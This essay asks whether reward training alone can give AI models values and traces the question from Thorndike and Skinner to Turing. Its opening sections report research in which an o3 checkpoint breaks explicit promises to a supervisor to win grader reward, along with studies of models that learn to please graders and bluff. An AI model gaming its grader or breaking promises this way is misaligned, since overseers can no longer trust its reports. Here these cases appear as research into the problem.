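# From Behaviorist Conditioning to Reward Training: Can Feedback Alone Give an AI Its Values?

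## What it would mean to instill values by reward

Reward training changes a learner's behavior by attaching consequences to it. Psychologists began to study the method in animals at the end of the nineteenth century. AI developers now use a related mathematical method, reinforcement learning, to build language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. The model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also want the model to have values, such as honesty, that hold in situations nobody tested. People have long asked whether rewards and punishments alone could instill such values in humans, and have more recently asked the same about machines.

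Suppose a developer asks a model thousands of questions, scores honest answers high and bluffs low, and trains the model until it stops bluffing. The model still answers honestly when given new questions of the same kind. It may have become honest. It may instead have learned to give whatever answer its grader, the person or program scoring it, will approve, which happened to be the honest one throughout training. Or it may have picked up a habit that only this kind of question triggers. The training record fits all three explanations equally well, a problem called underdetermination.

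The differences show only when circumstances change. If the grader begins to favor confident answers over honest ones, an honest model will keep giving honest answers, while a model that aims to please the grader will switch to confident ones. If the tasks change, a model that has learned only a habit will probably act as it would have without the training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate honesty from grader-pleasing. They used checkpoints (snapshots saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model from a capability-focused run without safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were swapped. They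 used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a statement as a test. Both copies then faced a coding job that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

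This experiment differs considerably from the developer's honesty training, since the run did not aim to make o3 honest. The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the more striking result. The experiment shows that a model can keep its word largely because of what it has learned about its grader, and that this dependence can grow as reward training continues. Højmark and colleagues also expect the tendency to vary with the setting. The same model might follow rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training, so the candidate explanations may be compatible.

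The phrase "scores honest answers high" raises a further difficulty. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer *y* to a question about some quantity *Y* is truthful when *Y* = *y*. It is honest when P(*Y* = *y* | *o*), the probability the system assigns to *y* given its observations *o*, is at least as high as the probability it assigns to any other value. A weather program with no measurement of sunshine can be honest about the sunshine but wrong. A grader normally has no access to the system's probabilities, so it can check an answer against the facts if it knows them, and otherwise against its own best guess.

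Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in the training set is right, the model may learn either to judge whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they differ on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that flawless feedback cannot rule out the second policy if the grader would err somewhere outside the training set and the training process is indifferent between equally capable systems. How often models learn the second policy in practice depends on whether real training is indifferent in that way, which the theorem does not establish.

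All this assumes that the scores favor honest answers, which is not a safe assumption either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards that a program can check automatically train a model to make claims it cannot support, and gives a way to tell before training whether a given reward will do so. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school mathematics, and the result may not carry over to larger models or open-ended work. A model that bluffs because bluffing was rewarded is easier to think about than the honest model, though, because its fault is visible in training and the remedy is a better reward.

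### Behavior, values, reinforcers and rewards

Behavior is what a learner does, and a trainer can observe it. Values, in the sense needed here, are stable dispositions that govern choices in new situations, including ones nobody observes. A cashier who counts out the right change under a camera is behaving honestly, but whether the cashier values honesty depends on what happens when the camera is off. This definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness, and it allows a learner to have a value to a greater or lesser degree.

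The American behaviorist B. F. Skinner held that consequences shape behavior and that they also explain what people call values. "Good things are positive reinforcers," he wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971; quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021). The philosopher William Rottschaefer, writing in the journal *Zygon*, thinks several of Skinner's interpreters misread him as claiming that good things are pleasant ones. The psychologist John Staddon, in *Values*, finds Skinner inconsistent, sometimes equating values with reinforcers and sometimes looking to evolution for their source.

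A reinforcer, in Skinner's usage, is any consequence that makes the behavior before it more frequent. The test he gives in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) is to count how often a response occurs, arrange for some event to follow it, and count again. If the response has become more frequent, the event is a reinforcer for that organism under those conditions. Skinner warned against identifying reinforcers in any other way, because what works on a horse may not work on a dog, and people who guess at what will reinforce others are mostly generalizing from themselves. He also answered the complaint that the definition is circular. He argued that classifying events by their effects is circular only if someone then explains the effect by saying that the event was reinforcing.

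Operant conditioning means changing how often a behavior occurs by controlling what follows it. A. Charles Catania and Andrew Barto, in the encyclopedia article *Reinforcement*, describe the standard case, a rat that presses a lever more often once each press delivers a food pellet. To count as reinforcement, the increase has to be in the response that produced the consequence. If pressing the lever brings a shock and the rat jumps about more, the shock has reinforced neither the pressing nor the jumping. When the learner does not yet produce the desired behavior, a trainer can use shaping, which means rewarding successive approximations to it. For example, a rat will rarely press a lever with a force near its own body weight, but a trainer can get it to do so by rewarding only the strongest presses and requiring more force as the presses get stronger.

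To an engineer, a reward is a number that a rule assigns to an action or an answer, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. The designers choose the rule before training starts, or train another model to supply the scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the numbers to adjust the policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the neural network and the actions are the pieces of text it produces.

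The number is a reward whether or not it changes behavior. Several current algorithms compare the rewards of different answers to the same question, so if every answer in a group scores 1, the model learns nothing from the reward. Skinner would not have called that 1 a reinforcer, because it changed no behavior. Saying that a developer "reinforced honesty" therefore makes two claims, that honest answers received higher numbers and that they became more common as a result. The designers can make the first claim true by choosing how to assign rewards, but they have to observe the model's behavior to find out whether the second is true.

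Food also reaches the rat, whereas the reward number goes to the training algorithm, which changes the network's internal settings. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to act in ways that reliably score well without representing its reward at all. The claim that a model pursues reward is therefore a hypothesis about what the training produced, and it does not follow from the developer's use of reward in training.

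### Where reward enters the making of a language model

Developers build a language model in roughly three stages, and only the last of them uses reward.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The right continuation is whatever the text contains next, and the algorithm moves the model toward it without anyone evaluating the model's conduct. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model answers George W. Bush and then rambles on through the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

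In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually good replies to questions. It is still learning to predict text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen set. If the examples show an assistant admitting ignorance, the model learns by imitation to produce such admissions.

Feedback training uses judgments of the model's own answers, or sometimes of other models' answers. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, the check can supply the reward. Lambert treats training on preferences and training on checkable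 rewards as separate methods, and for many engineering purposes they are. For the question of values, they belong together because the model learns from judgments of answers in both.

Catania and Barto compare supervised learning to a teacher and learning from feedback to a critic. A teacher supplies the answer the learner should have given, while a critic says how good the learner's answer was and can do so without knowing the right one. This makes feedback flexible and easy to give, since judging an essay takes less work than writing it. But a trainer can't reward a behavior until the learner produces it. If a model never admits ignorance, there are no admissions to reward, and the trainer must then use shaping or examples.

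When asked the same question about the president, Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through all the training stages, replied in two sentences and gave the dates of Bush's terms. We can't assume reward caused the improvement, because the model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The same problem arises with values. A model may be honest because of the text it was pretrained on, the replies it learned to imitate, or the scores it received, and we can't tell which from its behavior alone.

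It is also unclear what feedback adds to a model that has already learned from so much text. One view, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory, is that the later stages of training mostly draw out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He thinks this probably holds when the later training is light and fails for the most heavily trained models. For DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent pretraining its base model. That share has since grown. The theory is about abilities, and processor hours are a poor measure of influence on character, but the same doubt applies to dispositions. A reward may create honesty or select an honest manner from the many the model learned from text.

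### Two forms of the feedback-alone claim

The feedback-alone claim is that rewards and punishments suffice to instill values. The strong form of this claim concerns a blank learner, one that starts training with no leanings that matter. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed in the late 1940s to start with a machine with very little built in and educate it by reward and punishment. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1959 that reinforcement cannot explain how people come to use language. In a 1971 essay on chomsky.info, he attacked Skinner's wider account of human conduct, which he distinguished from Skinner's laboratory work.

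In the weak form of the claim, feedback alone can instill values in a model already pretrained on a vast body of human writing, with no example answers to imitate. The feedback can come from an AI grader that consults a list of written principles, provided that the model receives only the grader's verdicts in training.

No learner is blank. Even a network with random settings has a particular design and learning algorithm, which make it generalize in some ways and not others. A learner's prior is whatever it brings to training that affects how it generalizes. The best way to test the strong form is to hold the rewards fixed and change the learner. If very different learners develop the same dispositions from the same rewards, the rewards probably determine those dispositions. If the learners develop different dispositions, the rewards did not suffice, and the learners' priors must account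 for the difference.

To test the weak form, researchers would keep the pretrained model fixed and vary the feedback. They would compare copies that received feedback for honesty, copies that imitated honest examples, and copies that received neither. All would be tested on unfamiliar tasks, preferably ones where a lie would score better or where no grader seems to be present. If the copies that received neither are just as honest on these tasks as those that received feedback, the feedback has not instilled honesty. Repeating the experiment with a model pretrained on different text would show how much the result depends on the pretraining text.

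The answer also depends heavily on what "suffice" means. One convincing case would be enough to show that feedback can sometimes instill a value. Showing that it does so reliably would take many cases and some reason to expect the next model to behave like the last. The proof by Friedl and colleagues counts against a guarantee, under its stated conditions, but not against the claim that feedback can sometimes work. Further honest answers to the developer's original questions would support neither claim, since an honest model, a grader-pleasing model and a model with a narrow habit would all give the same ones.

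## Skinner's operant conditioning and teaching machines, 1898 to 1971

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats, one at a time, in wooden boxes with food outside and timed how long each took to get out. A cat could open one box by clawing at a loop, another by turning a button, and another by pressing a lever. Thorndike published the results in June 1898 as *Animal Intelligence*. According to Clark (2019), he wanted to find the origins of human mental faculties by studying simpler animals.

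Most of the cats clawed, bit and squeezed at whatever they could reach until some movement happened to release the catch. Thorndike then put them back and timed them again. One cat took 160 seconds to escape from the box with the loop, then 30, then 90, then 60. By its twenty-fourth trial it took 7. The cat had stopped making useless movements, and Thorndike saw no sign that it had found the right one by reasoning.

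Thorndike drew the law of effect from such results and stated it in full in 1911. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, the ones that promptly lead to satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur, while those that lead to discomfort become less likely. He defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to obtain. Under his second law, the law of exercise, repetition also strengthens a response. He thought these two laws explained all learning, including how people learn morals.

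The idea that consequences form character is therefore older than Skinner. But Thorndike held that every response comes from the animal's original nature meeting its environment, and that success selects among movements the animal already makes. The results from his boxes support this. Every cat he tried learned the loop, but five out of eight failed with a thumb latch. In another box, he opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned this too, but the lick dwindled to a quick turn of the head with a motion or two of the tongue. If Thorndike didn't open the door after such a feeble lick, the cat did not try again at once, although it would have done so with a latch that failed to open. He said he did not know why. Escape and food followed success in every box, so the reward alone can't explain these differences.

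### Cue, response and consequence

Skinner kept the core of Thorndike's law but dropped the idea of satisfaction, which an experimenter can't observe. Behaviorists came to speak of reinforcement instead, according to Washington State University's *A Short History of Behaviorism*. In *From Behaviorism to Teaching Machines to Enjoying Old Age*, Skinner (1989) wrote that his first book, *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), differed from the earlier work of Ivan Pavlov and John B. Watson in two ways. It treated behavior as shaped and maintained by its consequences rather than elicited by a stimulus, and it explained behavior without mentioning mental events or the nervous system. Pavlov's dogs got food whatever they did, and learned to salivate at a sound that came before it, while Skinner's rats got food only if they pressed a lever. Skinner called behavior like lever pressing operant because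 it operates on the environment.

Skinner measured behavior by the rate of responses. In his recorder, a pen stepped across a moving strip of paper at each response, so rapid responding produced a steep line and a pause produced a flat one. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Skinner hoped this device would become a sort of X-ray machine for psychology.

A full description of an operant includes a cue, a response and a consequence. Skinner's survey of the field, *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (*American Scientist*, 1957), describes a pigeon that pecked a lit plastic key for grain. The rule for delivering grain depended on whether the key was red, green or yellow, and the bird pecked in a different pattern for each color. The cue changes how probable the response is, but does not force it the way a tap on the knee forces a kick.

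Values are supposed to carry over to new situations, so it matters a good deal how conditioned behavior responds to new cues. Norman Guttman and colleagues at Duke University reinforced pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometers, then stopped the food and showed them other colors. The birds pecked fastest at the original color and considerably slower at one only 10 nanometers away. They also pecked more at colors toward the red end of the spectrum than at equally distant ones toward the violet end. The training had favored neither direction, so the difference presumably reflects something about pigeons' eyes. Conditioning carried over to new cues, but it weakened as the colors grew less like the original, and the birds' own senses helped determine which colors counted as similar.

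If the food stops altogether, the response declines to its original rate or lower, a process called extinction. How long this takes depends heavily on the schedule of reinforcement, the rule for which responses earn food. Skinner and Charles Ferster studied many schedules, of which four are basic.

| Schedule | What earns food | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time, such as 10 minutes | A pause after food, then steadily faster responding until the next food |
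| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average, such as 3 minutes | A constant rate |
| Fixed ratio | A set number of responses, such as 210 | A high rate, with a short pause after food |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around an average | A very high rate, even for little food |

Skinner argued that interval and ratio schedules produce different rates of pecking because they reinforce different moments. An interval schedule runs on a timer, so food becomes more likely the longer the bird waits, and the peck that earns it often comes after a pause. A ratio schedule counts pecks, so the successful peck usually comes in the middle of a run. He and Ferster tested this explanation by changing a variable-interval schedule so that only pecks after a three-second pause could earn food, and the rate dropped immediately. When they required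 the peck to come in a rapid burst, the rate rose. This is good evidence because they changed one feature of the reinforced moment and the rate moved in the predicted direction each time.

Birds that had earned food only now and then kept pecking much longer after the food stopped than birds that had earned it every time. One pigeon had gradually come to peck 900 times for each feeding. When Skinner cut off the food, the pigeon pecked 73,000 times in the next four and a half hours, more than four times a second.

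A reinforced habit does not always benefit the animal. In one experiment, a pigeon's peck earned food only if at least three minutes had passed since its last peck. Hungry pigeons peck faster, so a bird that got too little food pecked too soon, reset the timer and became hungrier. Skinner remarked that this could only lead to starvation, and the experimenters had to adjust the required pause to keep the birds' weight stable. He also noted that a variable-ratio schedule can keep an organism responding at a net loss, and gave the compulsive gambler as the human example.

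Skinner thought his findings about pigeons applied to people with little change. His colleague James Holland put people in a dark room and asked them to correct a pointer whenever it moved. They could see it only by pressing a button that lit the dial for an instant. When the pointer moved every three minutes, they rarely pressed the button just after a movement and pressed it more and more often as the next one approached, much as a pigeon pecks on a fixed-interval schedule. The similarity is striking, but Holland had also reduced the task to something a pigeon could do. Skinner concluded in the American Scientist article that, without clocks and counters, people show little if any superiority over the animals on such schedules.

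### A rule for the probability of a response

Skinner drew curves and distrusted theories of what lay beneath them. Others looked for equations. In 1951 Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed a rule for how a single reward changes a response. Let *p* be the probability that the animal makes the response on a given trial. If it does so and earns a reward, the new probability is

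*p′* = *p* + *a*(1 − *p*)

where *a*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The quantity 1 − *p* is the distance left to certainty, and each reward closes a fixed fraction of it. Suppose a rat starts with a 10% chance of pressing the lever and *a* is 0.2. Three rewarded trials give

0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28

0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.424

0.424 + 0.2 × 0.576 ≈ 0.539

The gains shrink from 0.18 to 0.144 to about 0.115. After ten rewarded trials, *p* is about 0.90, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. A corresponding rule, *p′* = *p* − *bp*, lowers the probability after a trial without reward.

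The rule captures the general shape of many learning curves, but its only record of the past is the current value of *p*. Two pigeons with the same *p* should therefore stop pecking equally quickly once the food stops, whichever schedules they were trained on. This is hard to reconcile with Skinner's finding that occasional reinforcement makes a habit much more persistent.

In *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning*, Wechsler, Shearer and Erk (2025) place Bush and Mosteller in a line of probabilistic models that goes back to Thorndike's law. They use a later model from that line, in which the learner keeps a running total of the payoffs from each behavior and chooses each behavior in proportion to its total. A rat whose totals start at 1 for pressing and 9 for everything else also presses 10% of the time. Three rewards of 1 raise its total for pressing to 4 out of 13, which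 makes the probability of pressing 0.31. If the totals had started at 0.1 and 0.9, the same rewards would have raised the probability to about 0.78. All three imaginary rats behave identically before training and receive identical rewards, yet they end at 0.31, 0.54 and 0.78, because the outcome also depends on how the learner is built.

The starting probability also affects how long it takes for a response to occur so that it can be rewarded. A response with a *p* of 0.1 occurs about once in ten trials, while one with a *p* of 0.0001 occurs about once in ten thousand.

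### Shaping and the wartime pigeons

Skinner ran into this difficulty during the Second World War while training pigeons to steer missiles. He describes the work in *Pigeons in a Pelican*, named after the glider bomb the birds were meant to guide. In 1940, at the University of Minnesota, he harnessed a pigeon to a hoist and taught it to steer toward a bull's-eye by moving its head. The food company General Mills later took up the project, and Skinner moved into the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill with a small team. It included Guttman and, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *B.F. Skinner and Animal Behavior*, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland.

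One day Skinner and his colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They planned to give it food after the first swipe, but the bird didn't swipe. Tired of waiting, they rewarded anything that faintly resembled a swipe, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then rewarded only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the bird was knocking the ball against the walls of the box. Skinner's 1938 book had reported experiments in successive approximation, but Peterson (2004) points out in *A Day of Great Illumination* that he had never before shaped a response by hand.

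For the missile, a lens projected an image of the target onto a translucent plate, and a pigeon pecked at the image for grain. Pecks away from the center let more air through valves on one side of the plate, and the difference in pressure controlled which way the missile turned. Stopping to eat would have interrupted the steering, so the team used schedules that produced long runs of pecking without food. One pigeon held its aim on a street corner in an aerial photograph for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. The team also trained the birds to peck harder by reinforcing more forceful pecks, until some birds inflamed the base of their beaks.

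The final design put three pigeons in the missile's nose and steered by majority vote. If the missile was falling toward two ships, at least two birds had to agree on one of them, and the system could then punish the third for its "minority opinion". A punished bird shifted at once to the majority's ship. The punishment depended on which ship the other birds chose, not on which ship was the better target, so it taught the bird to agree with the others.

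Skinner's pigeons never flew in combat. A committee of scientists watched a live pigeon track its target perfectly but could barely hide its amusement, and the government declined to continue the project. Skinner kept 30 of the birds. Six years later, they still struck their targets immediately and continued for some time without food rewards. This is impressive evidence that conditioning can last, but the birds were responding to their original targets, and a lasting habit of pecking at one shape is very different from a disposition that governs new choices.

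### Teaching machines

Skinner saw "a direct genetic connection" between the pigeon project and his next invention, a teaching machine. A visit to his daughter's classroom had persuaded him that schools ignored everything he had learned about reinforcement. Watters writes in *The Engineered Student* that all the pupils had to move at the same pace, which penalized both the quick and the slow, and that within days Skinner had built a mechanical device to address this. In a 1954 paper, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 12*, he estimated that a child needs about 25,000 reinforcements to become efficient at early arithmetic, but a teacher could arrange only a few thousand in the first four years of school.

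*Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) describes Skinner's devices and the reasoning behind them. In the 1920s, Sidney Pressey had built machines that scored multiple-choice tests and let the pupil try again after an error. Skinner wanted pupils to compose their answers instead. He thought recalling an answer was worth more than recognizing it, and he worried that the plausible errors a good multiple-choice question needs might strengthen wrong responses. Skinner's machine presented material in small frames, each so easy that the pupil would almost always answer correctly, and confirmed the answer immediately. He expected being right to work as the reinforcer, as grain had for his pigeons.

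Six frames taught a child to spell "manufacture". The first gave a definition of the word, which the child copied. The next two showed the parts it shares with "factory" and "manual", and the child copied those too. The fourth and fifth left out letters that occur twice in the word, and the last was a sentence with the whole word missing. Skinner called this gradual withdrawal of prompts "vanishing". In another program, students learned four lines of verse by filling in a few missing letters, then more of them, until after about 20 frames they could produce the lines with no text in front of them.

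Skinner tried the method on nearly 200 students at Harvard and Radcliffe, who worked through about 1,400 frames from a course on human behavior. Most of them felt they learned more in less time than by ordinary study. But he did not test them on the material, he had no comparison group, and he said that nobody had yet attempted a large-scale evaluation. In later controlled studies of programmed instruction, researchers found that writing out the answers improved learning only if the terms were new or technical. This counts somewhat against Skinner's explanation of how the machines worked. If students learned because their responses were reinforced, writing should have helped with familiar terms too. But a student who answers silently and turns out to be right is arguably reinforced as well, so the result is suggestive at most.

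A more basic problem is that the machines never relied on feedback alone. The first frame of the spelling program prints the word for the child to copy, and the machine for older students revealed the correct answer after every attempt. In Catania and Barto's terms, it was a teacher as well as a critic. Skinner defined teaching as the arrangement of reinforcement, and in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 1* he called programmed instruction a technique "taken directly from the operant laboratory". But a pigeon is not given the correct response in print, as his pupils were. Much of what the pupils learned may have come from the sentences they read, and the trial at Harvard could not separate that from the effect of feedback. Skinner also acknowledged that the machine itself does not teach. It brings the student into contact with whoever wrote the program,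 and the writer has to know the right answers beforehand.

### Skinner's theory of values

Skinner expected his methods to work far beyond the classroom. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) depicts a community built on them, and *Verbal Behavior* (1957), which Chomsky attacked in 1959, extends his analysis of behavior to language. *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) addresses values. The magazine profile *Skinner's utopia* describes it as a nonfiction version of *Walden Two*.

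*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* begins from the premise that almost all major problems involve human behavior, so solving them requires a technology of behavior as well as physics and biology. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's summary of the book, Skinner believed that traditional ideas of freedom, dignity and values stood in the way of such a technology. He rejected as prescientific the view that a person's behavior is at least partly their own achievement. He credited the environment, which had shaped the species through evolution and then the individual through reinforcement.

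Skinner treated value judgments in the same way. To call a thing good is to class it as a positive reinforcer. In Rottschaefer's account of the theory, calling something bad classes it as a negative reinforcer, meaning that removing or postponing it reinforces behavior. Electric shock is bad to a rat because the rat presses a lever more often when pressing postpones the shock.

In Skinner's account, people acquire moral values from their group, which praises what benefits it and blames what harms it. Because approval reinforces nearly everyone, the group's members come to behave accordingly. Thorndike had listed morals among the things his laws explained, but Skinner worked out the explanation, and his book is the earliest full statement in this history of the claim that feedback alone can instill values. Yet his learner is not entirely blank, because evolution has already made food and approval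 reinforcing. Without some such starting point, a trainer would have nothing to offer as a reward.

Gambling is an awkward case for Skinner's theory. A slot machine pays on a variable-ratio schedule, which Skinner studied in his laboratory, and the gambler keeps playing at a loss. Gambling is powerfully reinforcing, so by Skinner's definition it should be good, yet he plainly regarded the gambler's condition as pathological. He could point to the gambler's later losses, or to the survival of the culture, which he also counted as a kind of good. Either reply requires a standard for ranking one reinforcer above another, and the fact that both reinforce does not provide one. Staddon found a similar inconsistency in Skinner.

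Skinner strongly preferred positive reinforcement to punishment for teaching people to behave. He argued that punished people do not simply lose the inclination to misbehave and may only learn how to avoid being punished. In Murray Sidman's experiment on control by threat, a rat received a shock every 20 seconds unless it pressed a lever, which postponed the shock for another 20. The rat pressed steadily, but the pressing would fade unless it received an occasional shock. When Skinner and W. H. Morse repeated the procedure, their rat took several shocks at the start of every session before it settled down. Positive reinforcement also has to be maintained, since extinction sets in when the food stops, but this can happen slowly, as with the pigeon that pecked 73,000 times without getting food.

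These experiments measured how often an animal or a person repeated a simple act, usually in the same box, and did not test values. When Guttman varied the situation with colored lights, the response weakened. Skinner extrapolated from these results to human morality. In a 1971 essay (chomsky.info), Chomsky classed the resulting view as one version of a theory of human malleability.

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner translates the advice that you ought to tell the truth into a prediction that, if other people's approval reinforces you, you will be reinforced when you tell the truth. Someone who was honest for this reason would be more like the grader-pleasing model than the honest one. Skinner did not see this as a defect. He wrote that the problem was to get people to behave well, not to make them good, and he thought this should be done by designing better surroundings for them.

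## Turing's machines trained by reward and punishment, 1948 to 1951

In the summer of 1948, the year Skinner published *Walden Two*, Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganized machine that training organizes, and he wanted to train an artificial one the same way. A child's training depends largely on rewards and punishments, so he thought two inputs, one for pleasure and one for pain, might be enough to train the machine. The report did not appear in print until 1968.

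Turing called the design he studied most closely the P-type machine. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table gives each state an outward action and a digit, 0 or 1, which determines the next state. At the start, most of the digits are missing. When the machine reaches a state without a digit, it picks one at random, enters it in the table tentatively and acts on it. A pain signal erases all the tentative digits, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

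### A machine with five states

Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, give a simplified P-type machine small enough to work through by hand. From state *s*, a digit of 0 leads to state 2*s* and a digit of 1 leads to state 2*s* + 1. If the result is more than 5, the machine divides it by 5 and uses the remainder as the state, counting a remainder of 0 as state 5. The machine performs action A in states 1 and 4 and action B in the others.

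Suppose a teacher wants the machine to alternate between A and B. It starts in state 2, does B, and moves to state 4 because the digit there is a permanent 0. In state 4 it does A and happens to pick a 0. Twice 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so it moves to state 3 and does B. State 3 already holds a tentative 1, which sends the machine back to state 2, where it does B again. The teacher gives pain for the repeated B. This erases the 1 in state 3, which caused the mistake, but also the 0 in state 4, which was correct.

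The machine moves to state 4, does A, and picks a 1, which leads back to state 4. It does A again, and the teacher gives pain again. The pain erases the 1, so the machine picks a 0 instead and goes to state 3, where it does B. It picks a 0 there and goes to state 1, where it does A, then picks another 0 and goes to state 2, where it does B. The actions now alternate, so the teacher gives pleasure.

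| State | Action | Digit at the start | After the first pain | Just before pleasure | After pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | None | 0, tentative | 0, permanent |
| 2 | B | 0, permanent | 0, permanent | 0, permanent | 0, permanent |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative | None | 0, tentative | 0, permanent |
| 4 | A | None | None | 0, tentative | 0, permanent |
| 5 | B | 1, permanent | 1, permanent | 1, permanent | 1, permanent |

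From now on the machine will alternate forever. But it never entered state 5 during training, so the digit there was never tested. If someone put the machine in state 5, the permanent 1 would lead it to state 1, and it would alternate as before. A machine with a 0 in that place would stay in state 5 and do B forever. Because the two machines would have behaved identically throughout their training, they are an example of underdetermination, in about the smallest learner that can show it.

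The rule for pleasure is also drastic. If the teacher had given pleasure by mistake while state 4 held a tentative 1, the machine would have done A forever, and no amount of pain could have changed it. A single reward makes the response certain, whereas under Bush and Mosteller's rule it closes only a fraction of the remaining distance to certainty.

### What Turing trained, and later attempts

Turing had no computer that could run such a machine, so he worked with pencil and paper. His goal was to turn a P-type machine into a universal machine, which can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions and enough memory. He thought this was probably possible but difficult with the basic design. He succeeded when he added a tape as external memory.

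Turing found his method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way a child is really taught. He first ran the machine for thousands of steps under continuous pain, which kept it from settling into any habit, and watched its outward actions until he could work out which state it was in. After choosing the digits that would turn it into the machine he wanted, he let it wander from state to state, giving pleasure when it picked the right digit and pain when it picked a wrong one. The signals put the digits in place, but Turing had already worked out what each one should be, so a schoolteacher who could see only whether the sums were right could not have trained the machine this way.

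Copeland and Proudfoot think later researchers succeeded because they trained networks by slightly adjusting the strengths of connections, which let the networks approach the desired behavior smoothly. They contrast this with the all-or-nothing switches in another of Turing's designs, a network of simple units. The contrast seems to apply to the P-type machine too, since its digits are either erasable or permanent.

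According to Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, half a century passed before anyone reported running a P-type machine on electronic hardware. In a 2000 experiment, Rouly used the design to control a simulated mouse that could smell food and had to reach whichever of four feeding stations was active. Hunger replaced the teacher, and a fall in hunger counted as pleasure. None of the 255 mice without a learning mechanism survived. Of 255 mice with one, most also failed, several did slightly better, and three lasted so long that Rouly had to stop them. Those three had made about 20,000 movements each, against an average of 2,870, and had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring.

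The three survivors show that the design can work, but three out of 255 is a poor success rate. All the learning mice had the same design and the same rule for pleasure, so whether a mouse survived presumably depended on its random choices and what it happened to run into. Rouly had also supplied a library of ready-made behaviors suited to a mouse, so the survivors owed part of their success to the designer. Rouly, who later built a robot mouse that had to find its own battery charger, judges the P-type machine to be little more than a hill-climber, a system that keeps whatever improves its situation.

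### The child machine of 1950

Turing gave the idea its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper is famous for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play it well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to fill that storage. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

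Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. This is close to the blank learner in the strong form of the feedback-alone claim, but Turing thought the machine's initial structure mattered. He expected the experimenter to build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, which makes sense only if some machines learn more than others from the same lessons. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

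Turing defined reward and punishment by how the machine responds to them. Its builders must make events shortly before a punishment signal unlikely to recur, and events leading up to a reward signal more likely to recur. "These definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine," he added. An engineer can design such a machine so that a chosen signal reinforces its behavior, whereas Skinner had to find out by experiment what reinforced a given animal.

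Turing thought that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process" because they carry very little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he wrote, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly no more than the total number of rewards and punishments.

He did not give a derivation, but a counting argument supplies one. Suppose the teacher has to respond to each attempt with either a reward or a punishment. There are two possible responses to the first attempt, four possible sequences after two attempts, and 2ⁿ after *n* attempts. The pupil's design and its random choices also affect what it learns, but the teacher does not control them. By choosing the responses, the teacher can therefore lead the pupil to at most 2ⁿ different results. Picking out one lesson from *M* possible lessons requires

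2ⁿ ≥ *M*, or *n* ≥ log₂ *M*

Identifying the lesson takes log₂ *M* bits of information, and *n* rewards and punishments convey at most *n* bits.

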